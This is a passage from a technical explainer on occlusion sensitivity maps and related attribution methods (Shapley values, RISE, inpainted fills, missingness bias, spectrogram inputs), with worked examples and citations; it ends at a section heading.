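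The log-probability of a long answer tends to fall further just because the answer has more tokens. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) therefore divides the fall by the number of tokens, which makes answers of different lengths comparable but can dilute an important change. If removing a document lowers the log-probability of one name by 4 and affects nothing else in an answer of 100 tokens, the average fall is 0.04, whereas scoring the name alone would give 4.

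## Why can a region the model uses show no effect?

If two regions are redundant, meaning they carry the same evidence, hiding either one alone has little effect. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and a classifier needs only one of them to output "dog". Hiding one dog changes nothing because the other is still visible, so the occlusion map is blank over both dogs, even if the model relies on nothing else in the picture.

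Occlusion can also give a region too much credit. If a classifier predicts "cyclist" only when it detects both a person and a bicycle, hiding either one removes the whole output, so each gets full credit for it.

### Two regions and two rules

Suppose each of two regions has the value 1 when it is visible and 0 when it is hidden. A model that follows an OR rule outputs 1 if at least one region is visible, while a model that follows an AND rule outputs 1 only if both are.

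| What the model sees | Output under OR | Output under AND |
|---|---|---|
| Both regions | 1 | 1 |
| Only the left region | 1 | 0 |
| Only the right region | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If a classifier outputs 1 when either of two regions is present (OR), hiding one region alone doesn't change the output, so each region scores 0 even though the two together account for the entire output. If it outputs 1 only when both are present (AND), each region scores 1, and the scores add up to twice the output.

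A network can behave like this without containing a literal OR. For example, it might score "dog" by the strongest response of a dog detector anywhere in the image. If the two dogs produce responses of 5.0 and 4.8, hiding the stronger one lowers the logit by 0.2, hiding the weaker one has no effect, and hiding both lowers it by 5.0. Measuring log-odds instead of probability would help if the probability were saturated, but here the logit itself barely changes when only one dog is hidden.

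When two regions give the model the same evidence, a larger window helps only if they are close together. A window large enough to cover two dogs at opposite ends of a photograph would also hide nearly everything between them. The same problem occurs in spectrograms, where the harmonics of a single note can duplicate each other at widely separated frequencies.

### Averaging over every combination

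Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko named redundancy as the main weakness of their 2008 method, which makes one attribute unknown at a time. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) call this approach "myopic" in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*. In their example, someone is asked for the value of "1 OR 1" with one of the numbers masked. The answer is still 1 whichever number is masked, so each number seems irrelevant.

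Their remedy is to measure how much each feature adds to every possible subset of the others. Write v(S) for the model's output when only the regions in S are visible, n for the number of regions and s for the number in S. The score of region i is then

φ_i = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. This is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group among its members. The weights have a simple meaning. If we reveal the regions one at a time in a random order, the fraction in square brackets is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i. So the Shapley value is the average rise in the output when region i appears, over all possible orders.

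It is the only rule with four properties:

- The scores add up to the difference between the full output and the output with everything hidden.
- Two regions that always have the same effect get the same score.
- A region that never has any effect gets zero.
- If a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

Under OR, the region that appears first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Under AND, the region that appears second raises the output. Each region comes first in half of the orders, so both rules give each region a score of one half.

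Štrumbelj and Kononenko give each value in "1 OR 1" a score of 1/8 because they hide a value by averaging the output over 0 and 1. With both values hidden, the average output is 3/4, which leaves only 1/4 for the two to share. The same method gives each value in "1 AND 1" a score of 3/8. Shapley values therefore depend on the fill, as occlusion scores do.

### Occlusion as one term of the Shapley value

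One of the subsets in the formula contains every region except i. Its term is the full output minus the output with only region i hidden, which is the occlusion score. This term has weight 1/n, so with 49 windows, the occlusion score gets about 2% of the weight in each Shapley value.

The empty subset, at the other extreme, also has weight 1/n, and its term measures the region's effect when all the others are hidden. With only two regions, these are the only two terms. In the OR example, the region's effect is 0 when the other region is visible and 1 when it is hidden, and in the AND example these values are reversed.

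Averaging avoids the blank map, but it gives both rules the same scores, one half for each region, so a user can't tell whether the model needed both regions or only one of them. Occlusion scores are 0 and 0 if either region is enough, and 1 and 1 if both are needed, so they do distinguish the rules if the user also knows the output with both regions hidden.

### How each method shares out interactions

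Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, explain both failures with one rule. They split a model's output into the effect each input variable has by itself and the interactions among sets of variables. For two regions, the interaction is

J = v(both) − v(left) − v(right) + v(neither)

A negative interaction means the regions partly duplicate each other, and a positive one means their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. Deng and colleagues prove that hiding one variable at a time credits each variable with its own effect plus the full value of every interaction it belongs to. The Shapley value instead divides each interaction equally among the variables involved.

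| Rule | Own effect of each region | Interaction | Occlusion score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − ½ = ½ |
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + ½ = ½ |

One example is a classifier that recognises a study room. A book adds 3 to the output, and a desk, a lamp and a book together add another 2. Hiding the book lowers the output by 5, and hiding the desk or the lamp lowers it by 2. These effects total 9 for an output of 5 because occlusion counts the three-way interaction three times. The Shapley values are 3.67 for the book and 0.67 each for the desk and lamp, which add up to 5 before rounding.

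As in the stride examples, irrelevant pixels share the score of a window that covers them when the score comes from an interaction. If a window covers the desk and some bare wall, the wall pixels also score 2, although they take no part in the interaction. Deng and colleagues say this violates one of their principles for a faithful attribution, that a variable should receive nothing from interactions it doesn't belong to. Using Shapley values for the same patches wouldn't solve this, since the wall would still share the desk's score. Avoiding it requires a separate score for each pixel, which brings back the problems of one-pixel windows.

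Deng and colleagues also checked their formulas on a small network trained on handwritten digits. Using only the effects of single variables and interactions between pairs, they reproduced the occlusion scores with an average error of about 2.5%. But they replaced the hidden values with slightly altered copies of the originals, and interactions among many variables matter little for such small changes. A grey square changes the input much more, so the error for an ordinary occlusion map could be far larger.

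### When scores add up

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* defines a test called sensitivity-n. A method passes for a given n if, for every set of n features, the sum of their scores equals the fall in output when all n are removed together. Occlusion of single features passes for n = 1 by definition. None of the methods in the paper passes for every n unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature can't describe how features interact.

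Shapley values have the same limitation. They always pass when n is the total number of features, but they fail at n = 1 in the OR example, because each region scores one half although hiding it alone doesn't change the output.

The researchers then measured how close several methods came to passing. For each n, they drew 100 random sets of n features, removed each set in turn, and calculated the correlation between the summed scores and the change in output. In every experiment, the correlation for occlusion fell steadily as n grew, although on simple models it stayed fairly high even for medium-sized sets. On a shallow network that judged the sentiment of film reviews, all the methods gave equivalent results because the network was almost linear.

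In a separate example, they removed pixels from a handwritten zero in the order of importance each method gave them. Occlusion's ranking lowered the output faster for about the first 20 pixels. After that, the ranking from integrated gradients, which averages the gradient between a blank input and the real one, did better. They conclude that occlusion is better at finding the few most important features, and that the gradient methods are preferable for effects that involve many features.

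If the windows cover the image without overlapping, the user can check for interactions between regions by adding up the occlusion scores and comparing the total with the fall in output when the whole image is hidden, which takes only one more run. A total far below that fall suggests redundancy, as under OR, and a total far above it suggests that the model needs some regions together. A close match is less informative, because the two kinds of interaction can cancel out.

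### The case for hiding one region at a time

An occlusion score measures how much the model's output changes when only one region is hidden. In the photograph with two dogs, hiding either dog alone doesn't change the output, so zero is the correct score for each. These scores don't show that the model ignores the dogs, because one dog was always visible.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace this kind of reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike except in one respect. They apply the idea to 26 explanation methods and argue that the Shapley value has advantages over other ways of summarising the comparisons. But occlusion has the advantage of always comparing against the real input. The Shapley value gives equal total weight to each number of visible regions, so about half of its weight falls on comparisons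 where more than half of the image is missing. An ordinary classifier was trained on nothing like those images, so its outputs for them may be poor evidence of how it handled the original.

Sarpong and Commey think the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method rests on different assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

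Occlusion, which hides one region at a time, also needs far fewer model runs than trying every combination of hidden regions. The table gives the number of runs for an image divided into 49 regions, including some compromises between the two methods.

| Procedure | Runs for 49 regions |
|---|---|
| Hide each region alone | 50 |
| Hide each region alone and every pair | 1,226 |
| Remove regions in turn for as long as the prediction survives | 50 |
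| Average over 4,000 random masks | 4,000 |
| Estimate Shapley values from ten random orders, hiding and restoring every region | 990 |
| Calculate Shapley values exactly | 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion |

### Hiding pairs

The most direct test for redundancy is to hide two regions together and compare the joint drop with the sum of their separate drops. The joint drop is 1 under both OR and AND, but the sum is 0 under OR and 2 under AND.

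Hiding every pair of n regions takes n(n − 1)/2 tests, which is manageable for 49 regions but grows to 195,000 for 625. A faster approach is to keep one suspicious region hidden and scan the rest of the image again, which takes one extra scan per suspicious region. If a region that had no effect before now causes a large drop, the two carry the same evidence. Neither method detects three copies of the same evidence, since hiding any two leaves the third in view.

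It is easy to try every combination when there are only two parts to hide. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) does this for language models that describe video clips with sound. It records the logit of a word with the full clip, with the audio silenced, with the video replaced by black frames, and with both hidden. Those four runs give exact Shapley values for sound and picture, and their interaction. If a dog appears and barks, silencing the audio might hardly affect the logit of "dog", but hiding both would show that the model had used one or the other.

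### Random masks

RISE hides many regions at once, at random. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a pixel as the model's average output over all the masks that leave that pixel visible. They make each mask in three steps:

1. Draw a coarse grid and keep each cell with probability p, setting the rest to zero.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, with smooth interpolation so that the mask has no sharp edges.
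3. Crop it to the size of the image at a random offset, so that the cell borders fall in different places each time.

The method multiplies the image by each mask, runs the model on the result, and adds up the masks to make a map, weighting each by the class probability the model returned. Using a coarse grid instead of separate pixels reduces the number of possible masks, and so the number of samples needed. In one example, a network gave some probability to "cow" for a photograph of sheep, and the map showed that it had confused the one black sheep with a cow.

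With p = ½, each of the two regions in the OR example scores 1, because the output is always 1 when either is visible. An irrelevant region scores ¾, because at least one of the important regions is visible in ¾ of the masks on average. Under AND, each important region scores ½ and an irrelevant one scores ¼. So RISE detects redundant evidence, but its scores are meaningful only relative to one another, because even a region that doesn't matter can score well above zero.

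The gap between relevant and irrelevant regions also shrinks when the evidence is repeated. If k regions each suffice on their own, the gap is 1/2^k, or about 0.03 for five regions. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses 4,000 masks on an 8 × 8 grid. If half of them leave a given cell visible, the sampling error in that cell's average can be as large as 0.011, which would make a gap of 0.03 hard to see. Hiding the 64 cells one at a time would take only 65 runs.

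### Searching for a sufficient region

Other methods search for a small part of the input that is enough to preserve the prediction, instead of scoring every region. Covert and colleagues list several of them.

A simple version of this search hides the regions one at a time and leaves each one hidden if the prediction stays the same. When either of two regions is enough for the prediction (OR), the search hides one and keeps the other, and when the model needs both (AND), it keeps both. This takes one model run per region, the same as ordinary occlusion. If revealing more of the image never lowers the output, hiding any of the remaining regions as well would change the prediction.

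The result depends, however, on the order in which the search hides regions. With two redundant dogs, the search keeps whichever it reaches last, and a user who sees only that result might think the other dog had no effect. The surviving set also may not be the smallest. If region A is enough by itself, and so are B and C together, a search that hides A first will end with B and C. Guaranteeing the smallest set can require trying every combination. Repeating the search in several random orders gives some idea of the alternatives, but each repeat takes another 49 runs.

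### Shapley values for sound

In some language models that answer questions about audio, replacing the entire recording with noise or silence hardly affected accuracy. This test is occlusion with the whole recording as the window, so it can miss evidence the model uses in the recording if the question's wording provides the same evidence. Researchers have more recently applied Shapley values to such models.

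In *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, Morais and Fuentes (2025) hid combinations of words and short stretches of sound, and estimated Shapley values from ten random orders. They tested two older models on multiple-choice questions about music. Audio accounted for only 21% to 23% of the total attribution in Qwen-Audio, the more accurate model, compared with 47% to 50% in MU-LLaMA. But when Qwen-Audio correctly reported a bell, the positive scores for the word "bell" matched the part of the recording where the bell rang. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) extends the approach to speech recognition from sound and video.

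In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) estimate Shapley values for five newer models on 7,000 questions about synthetic sound scenes. They divide each ten-second clip into 20 half-second windows. Exact Shapley values would need 2²⁰ runs, more than a million, for each question. Their software instead hides the windows one by one in a random order and then restores them in the same order, which takes 41 runs. They allow 200 runs per question, enough for nearly five such passes. Ordinary occlusion would need 21 runs per question.

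Hiding the windows and then restoring them in the same order measures each window in any pair once with the other visible and once with the other hidden. A single pass therefore gives exact Shapley values if the model has no interactions among three or more windows. If three windows contain the same evidence, each pass gives one half to two of them and zero to the third, although the correct value for each is one third. After five passes, a window's score would typically still be off by about 0.1.

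Morais and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only from averages over thousands of questions, not from the map for any single question. Across the five models, 67% to 73% of wrong answers still had more attribution on the relevant sound than its length alone would predict. The share for all answers was almost the same, at 69% to 73%, so whether the attribution fell on the right sound was a poor indicator of whether the answer was correct.

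## What should be put in place of the hidden region?

A standard image classifier can't take in a picture with a hole in it. Every pixel needs a value, so hiding a region means writing something else there, and the model responds to that too. Let u be the output the model would give if the region's content were simply unknown. The occlusion score then has two parts:

score = [f(x) − u] + [u − f(x with fill)]

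Hiding a region changes the classifier's output through two effects, and only their sum can be measured. The first is the effect of losing the original content, which is what the user wants to know. The second is the effect of the fill, including the edges where it meets the rest of the picture. If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.50, the lost content may account for the whole drop of 0.30, or for only 0.05, with the fill causing the other 0.25.

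In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) slid a 53-pixel grey square over 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how much the probability changed at positions outside the box around the labelled object. The average change was 0.09 with the grey square, and 0.04 when an inpainter, a network that paints in missing parts of a picture, filled the same windows with matching scenery. Much of the difference probably comes from the grey itself, though an inpainter that restores a familiar background also restores any evidence in it.

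### The usual fills

| Fill | What remains of the original | What it adds | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, grey or another constant | Nothing inside the window | A flat patch with hard edges | The object has the same colour, or the patch looks like something else |
| Mean colour of the training images | Nothing inside the window | The same, in a less extreme colour | As above |
| Blur | Colours and large shapes | An oddly smooth patch | The model can still recognise the blurred object |
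| Noise | Nothing if it replaces the pixels; a lot if it is weak and added to them | Grain and hard edges | The model responds to the grain |
| Patch from another image | Nothing inside the window | Real texture, with seams | The patch brings in evidence for some class |
| Generated content | Whatever the surroundings imply | A plausible scene | The generator rebuilds the object or invents another |

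A patch of constant colour hides something only if it differs from what was there. A black square over a black tyre changes almost nothing, so the tyre scores near zero even if the network depends on it. The patch can also resemble a real object. Agarwal and Nguyen show five versions of one photograph of a white dog, each with different parts greyed out, and the network labelled four of them "paper towel".

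Grey is popular because it is close to the average colour of ImageNet photographs. It is also often the result of filling the region with zero, because software usually subtracts the mean colour from an image before passing it to the network. Zero is mean grey if the region is filled after that subtraction, but black if it is filled before. Captum fills the region with 0 by default, so the result can be either colour.

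Whether a colour is neutral depends on the kind of image. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* fills regions of semiconductor wafer maps with zeros, which already represent background in those maps. A blur would mix in neighbouring values and might leave enough of a defect for the classifier to detect. On microscope slides, Innani and colleagues warn that a solid patch looks like no tissue at all and distorts the scores. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) considers several candidates for medical images, including the image's mean, the midpoint between its darkest and brightest values, and the average of healthy scans, but finds no clear criterion for which is neutral. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports that the fill can also change which explanation method appears best, which the section on checking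 maps discusses.

The effect of noise depends on how the software applies it. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* adds weak noise to pixel values centred so that 0 is the mean colour, then clips the results to the range 0 to 1. The clipping changes the image more than the noise does, because it turns every darker-than-average pixel into the mean colour. Moderately bright pixels stay nearly the same, so this fill hides a dark object much better than a bright one.

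Blurring a region leaves a surprising amount of information in it. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 whole photographs that had been correctly classified, the probability of the right class still averaged 0.32, compared with about 0.001 for guessing. They also compared four fills on 1,000 bird photographs, replacing everything inside the bird's outline. The network Inception-v3 correctly classified 92.3% of the originals, 26.4% with the bird blurred, 13.3% with it greyed out, 8.9% with it replaced by generated background and 4.4% with it replaced by noise.

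Agarwal and Nguyen conclude that inpainting removes the bird's features better than blur or grey does. This is plausible because the bird's shape is still visible in the other versions. But accuracy can fall either because the evidence is gone or because the fill confuses the network, and this test doesn't separate the two. For example, noise gave the lowest accuracy even though it left the bird's outline visible. Zero accuracy isn't the right target either, because a stretch of open water may be real evidence for a seabird.

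### Averaging over what might have been there

Probability theory offers a definition of u. If the content of the region is unknown, the model's output should be an average over everything that could be there, with likelier content counting for more:

p(c | rest) = Σ p(patch | rest) · p(c | rest, patch)

The sum runs over all possible values of the hidden patch. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko used this idea in 2008, alongside two alternatives: using a classifier that accepts "unknown" as a value, and retraining the classifier without the attribute.

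Filling the window with the mean colour can give a different result from this average. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be black or white, and the classifier outputs 1 for either colour but 0 for grey. The average output is 1, but filling the pixel with the average colour, grey, gives 0. Blücher and colleagues therefore regard any method that uses a single fill as outside this theory and "potentially unreliable". They include single fills from image generators, because one plausible picture is only one sample.

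There are two ways to choose the weights. Conditional sampling uses p(patch | rest), so the fill has to suit its surroundings. Marginal sampling uses p(patch), which ignores the surroundings, and in practice this means pasting in patches from other images. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two agree only when the features are independent, and neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

Conditional and marginal sampling can give very different scores. Suppose a window covers part of a zebra's flank, and the classifier gives "zebra" a probability of 0.9 if the window contains stripes and 0.2 otherwise. The rest of the flank is striped, so a conditional sampler draws stripes 95% of the time. The average output is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865, and the region's score is the drop from 0.9, which is 0.035. A marginal sampler fills the window with patches from other photographs. If 1% of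 those patches contain stripes, the average output is 0.207 and the score is 0.693.

Content that can be predicted from its surroundings therefore gets a low conditional score even if the model relies on it. Redundancy looks the same on the map but has a different cause. When an image contains two redundant dogs, the model can still use the second after the first is hidden. Here the score is low because the fill restores the stripes, even though the model may have no other evidence to use.

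Zintgraf and colleagues compared marginal and conditional sampling on photographs of an ostrich and a saxophone. They concluded that marginal sampling gave too much importance to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours. The maps from conditional sampling were more concentrated on the objects. Whether those maps are more accurate depends on whether a score should measure what the model uses or the information that pixels add beyond their surroundings.

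### A conditional sampler from 2016

Nobody knows the true distribution of image patches, so conditional sampling requires a model of it. The version that Zintgraf and colleagues published in 2016 uses a simple one:

1. Take a window of 10 × 10 pixels and place it inside a patch of 14 × 14, as near the centre as possible.
2. Treat the larger patch's 588 colour values as a draw from a multivariate normal distribution. Its mean and covariance come from about 25,000 ImageNet patches.
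3. Keep the 288 values in the border and draw 20 sets of values for the 300 inside it.
4. Run the classifier on each of the 20 filled images, average the class probabilities, and compute the weight of evidence against the intact image.
5. Move the window by one pixel and repeat. Each pixel's score is the average over all the windows that covered it.

For a normal distribution, step 3 has an exact solution. If b holds the border values, the mean of the values inside is

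μ_in + Σ_in,border · Σ_border⁻¹ · (b − μ_border)

where μ denotes means and Σ covariances. The spread of the samples around this mean is the same for every border. Such a model can carry a patch of sky across the window, but it can't draw an eye. It also knows nothing beyond a border about two pixels wide, so it can't tell that the window is in the middle of a face.

On a 224-pixel image, this procedure requires 46,225 windows and about 925,000 runs. In 2016 this took half an hour per image for AlexNet, an hour for GoogLeNet and five hours for VGG. The 2017 version of the paper uses 10 samples, because more made no significant difference, and reports average times of 20, 30 and 70 minutes for the same three networks.

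### Image generators as fills

A generative network can fill the hidden region using much more of the picture than a thin border. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) compared mean colour, blur and random colours with three fills computed from the visible pixels: a local average and the outputs of two generative networks. Its method searches for a region that matters instead of sliding a window, but it also needs a fill. The fills computed from visible pixels produced fewer stray patches, and the stronger generator left the smallest share of the map outside the object's box. A known flaw of this measure is that some of the map should fall outside the box if the model uses the background.

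Chang and colleagues also explain why methods that delete parts of the input are prone to artefacts. With 1,000 classes, a strange patch can lower the probability of the right class by raising any of the other 999, but it is much less likely to raise one particular class by accident. Occlusion sensitivity measures drops in probability, so it is prone to these artefacts.

Agarwal and Nguyen used an inpainter to fill the hidden region in ordinary occlusion, with a 29-pixel window and a stride of 3. The maps changed less with window size on two of three similarity measures. The error in locating the object fell slightly, from 41.9% to 38.95%, but drawing a box around the whole picture also gives an error of about 39%.

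One of their examples shows the zebra problem in a real picture. When a grey square hid part of a freight car, the probability of "freight car" fell from 0.832 to 0.391. When an inpainter filled the same part instead, it completed the car, and the probability fell less. A small window on a large object may produce a blank map because the inpainter redraws the part that the window hides. When the same inpainter was used to fill in the background around a bird, it added feathers and beaks.

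Newer generators make more convincing pictures. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion to study a network that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. When they replaced the detected seals with ice or water in 44 test images, the network found no seals in 36 of them (82%). Pasting the original seals onto new backgrounds, from deserts to offices, stopped the network from detecting them in only 42 of 660 pictures. These results are good evidence that the network relies mainly on the seals rather than the ice.

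A third test was harder to interpret. The researchers asked the generator to replace the seals with boats, but only 20 of the 44 edits contained a plausible boat. The network still reported seals in 10 of those. The network may confuse boats with seals, or the generator may have drawn boats that looked like seals. The other 24 edits removed the seals without adding a boat, much as in the first test. By the paper's figures, however, detections vanished in only 16 of them, or 67%, compared with 82% in the first test. The samples are small, but the wording of the request may have affected the result. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues list the random seed, the generator's settings and the accuracy of the outlines as further influences.

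Generators can fail in other ways. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion to repaint parts of an image as the classifier's second-choice class. It repaints at most half the image because beyond that the generator often just adds another object. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removes objects with a recent generator, Nano Banana 2, and raises the concern that it may also alter pixels outside the hidden region. The researchers repeated the experiment with an older inpainter of a different type, and their main finding held. Using a second generator is a sensible check for occlusion too. Copying the original pixels back outside the window would prevent stray changes there, but might leave a visible seam.

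Computing time is another obstacle. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues cite a speed for Stable Diffusion of 50,000 images in five days on one GPU, or about 9 seconds per image. At that rate, filling each of the 169 positions of a 32-pixel window once, at a stride of 16, would take 24 minutes. They expect faster generators to reduce the time greatly.

### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named a model's tendency to respond to the hiding itself "missingness bias". They took 10,000 ImageNet photographs and blacked out more and more 16-pixel squares. With half of each picture hidden at random, the predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a photograph with scattered black squares somewhat resembles.

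The network changed its answers quickly even when the least relevant squares were hidden first. Once a quarter of the image was hidden, most of its new answers were unrelated to the picture. This bias appeared in every convolutional network the researchers tested, including one trained to resist adversarial changes. Filling the squares with the mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel was about as bad as using black. Blurring them reduced the bias but left their content partly recognisable.

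These experiments hide many squares at once, while an occlusion map hides one window at a time. A single small window doesn't make the image look like a crossword, so the bias is probably much smaller. The results apply more directly to methods such as LIME, which hides random sets of regions and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours, and for ResNet-50 the regions it rated most important agreed between colours hardly more often than randomly chosen regions would.

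### Dropping patches from a transformer

A vision transformer can skip the hidden region, whereas a convolutional network needs a complete grid to slide its filters over. The transformer turns each patch into a token marked with its position, and its attention layers then accept any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues removed the tokens of hidden patches and let the rest keep their original positions, so they didn't need a fill colour. If a window covers only part of a patch, their method drops the whole token, so the hidden area can be larger than the user asked for.

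With half its tokens dropped, the transformer still spread its predictions roughly evenly over the classes, and when a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. For one masked picture of a flatworm, it predicted "sea slug", while ResNet-50 predicted "cliff dwelling". Dropping tokens accounts for only part of this advantage, because a transformer with blacked-out pixels also showed much less bias than ResNet-50, though more bias than a transformer with dropped tokens.

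Jain and colleagues found evidence that dropping tokens greatly reduces missingness bias. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) says it causes no such bias, which is too strong. An ordinary vision transformer learns from complete sets of patches, so a reduced set is still an off-distribution input.

### Training with parts missing

Another remedy is to train the classifier on masked images. Jain and colleagues trained new copies of their networks on images with half the patches missing. ResNet-50's predictions then changed much less as patches were removed, and its LIME explanations became distinguishable from random ones. The training made little difference to the transformer with dropped tokens.

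A network retrained on masked images is a different model from the original and may have learned to use different evidence. If half the picture is often hidden during training, the network may come to rely on more regions, so that hiding any one of them has less effect. A map of the retrained network may therefore be wrong about the original. This problem does not arise if developers train with masks from the start and deploy that network.

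A more recent proposal leaves the network's weights alone. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, begin with a transformer that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, it answers "healthy", although the tumour is still in view. Their method, MCal, corrects the logits z with a matrix W and a vector b:

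corrected logits = Wz + b

MCal fits W and b so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the intact one. This is a convex problem, so ordinary optimisation finds the best solution. W and b contain 20 parameters for four classes but about a million for 1,000 classes, which makes overfitting a risk. MCal can undo a general shift towards "healthy". The temperature scaling in ReCalX can't, because it never changes which class has the highest probability.

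Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without masking. On medical images, text and tables, MCal often reduced this bias more than retraining did, without harming accuracy. But MCal aims to restore the original prediction even when the mask covers the tumour, so it may also cancel part of a justified drop. MCal also alters the classifier, as Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge, so if a hospital uses the uncorrected version, a map of the corrected one doesn't strictly describe the model in use.

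MCal would also do little for most occlusion maps. For images, it has separate corrections for different amounts hidden, spaced one sixteenth of the picture apart, and uses the nearest one. On a 224-pixel image, a window less than about 40 pixels wide hides an area closer to zero than to one sixteenth, so MCal would correct the image as if nothing were hidden.

### Realistic images or the model's raw response?

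Researchers disagree about whether the fill should be realistic. Chang and colleagues argue that a grey or noisy fill tests how the classifier responds to images outside its training distribution, which is seldom what anyone wants to know. Blücher and colleagues add that unrealistic inputs make manipulation easier. Someone could build a model that uses a forbidden attribute on real data but not on the unrealistic inputs that an explanation method creates.

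The case for the raw response is that realistic fills mix facts about the world into an explanation of the model. Suppose regions A and B always match, and the model uses only A. Marginal sampling correctly gives A a positive score and B zero. With conditional sampling, hiding A has no effect because the sampler copies it from B, so both regions score zero. Conditional Shapley values give each region half the credit. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes that they break the rule that a feature the model never uses should score zero.

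*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the right choice depends on the application. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) gives the example of a teenage grandmother, an impossible combination that may not matter to someone who only wants to trace a model's decision boundary. Conditional sampling makes more sense for someone who doesn't want to penalise a model for failing on inputs it will never receive.

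Occlusion maps usually serve the first purpose. A user who suspects that a dog classifier relies on lawns wants to know what happens when the lawn is missing, but a generator will restore the grass as long as some of it is visible. A plain fill is better at finding such a dependence but more likely to raise a false alarm, because a drop with a grey window may come from the grey. A drop with a convincing generated fill probably comes from the lost content, but no drop may mean only that the generator restored the evidence.

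Scanning with both fills is more informative than choosing one, and it takes one extra scan plus the time to generate the fills. Since f(x) is the same in both scans, subtracting one map from the other leaves only the difference between the model's responses to the two fills. Where that difference is large, neither score is a safe measure of the hidden content.

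## What goes wrong when the input is a spectrogram?

Most sound classifiers take as input a spectrogram, a grid computed from the recording that shows the energy of the sound at each time and frequency. The grid has the same form as a greyscale image, so code written for photographs can slide a window over it and produce an occlusion map. But filling the window with zeros can mean silence, an average level or the loudest sound in the clip, depending on the scale. A window of fixed size also covers a much wider range of frequencies near the top of the grid than near the bottom.

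### From a recording to a grid

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, often 16,000 per second. McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis*, describe many ways to turn it into a grid. A common one, the log-mel spectrogram, takes five steps:

1. Cut the recording into short overlapping frames, typically 10 to 30 milliseconds long, and fade each frame towards zero at both ends.
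2. Apply the Fourier transform to each frame. This gives a complex number for each frequency. Its magnitude is the strength of that frequency, and its phase is the position of the wave in its cycle. The results for all the frames together are the short-time Fourier transform (STFT).
3. Square the magnitudes and add them up within mel bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly matching human hearing.
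4. Take the logarithm, usually in decibels, where each step of 10 dB multiplies the energy by ten.
5. Standardize the values by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, usually those of the training data.

The mel scale converts a frequency f in hertz to

m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700)

In *Robustness of Neural Architectures for Audio Event Detection*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) used 64-millisecond frames that start every 25 milliseconds, and 64 frequency bands between 0 and 8,000 Hz. A ten-second clip becomes a grid of 64 rows and 400 columns. If the bands are evenly spaced on the mel scale, neighbouring centres are about 28 Hz apart at the bottom of the grid and 320 Hz apart at the top, so a window eight rows high covers roughly 0 to 290 Hz at the bottom and 5,440 to 8,000 Hz at the top.

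### Why a spectrogram isn't a picture

A dog in a photograph is still a dog if it moves up or to the right. Moving a sound to the right in a spectrogram only makes it happen later, but moving it up raises its pitch and can turn it into a different sound. McLoughlin and colleagues add that enlarging a shape in a spectrogram changes its duration and its range of frequencies, whereas enlarging a dog in a photograph only makes it look closer. *Audio Spectrogram Representations for Processing with Convolutional Neural Networks* had warned in 2017 that two-dimensional convolutional networks can't treat linear-frequency spectrograms as images.

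Nearness is also weaker evidence that two cells of a spectrogram belong together than it is for two pixels of a photograph. Two patches of the same texture in a photograph may both be grass, but McLoughlin and colleagues note that similar textures at 0–50 Hz and at 16–18 kHz are unlikely to be related. Conversely, one sound can occupy many separate rows. Two simultaneous sounds can also add energy to the same cell. Hiding that cell removes part of each, so a high score there doesn't show which sound the model was using.

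Some researchers give an image network a coloured plot of the spectrogram, in which a colour map such as blue–green–yellow represents loudness. A grey square in such a plot doesn't correspond to any loudness. McLoughlin and colleagues see no logical justification for using coloured spectrograms, because the colours depend on the plotting software and even its version.

### What zero means

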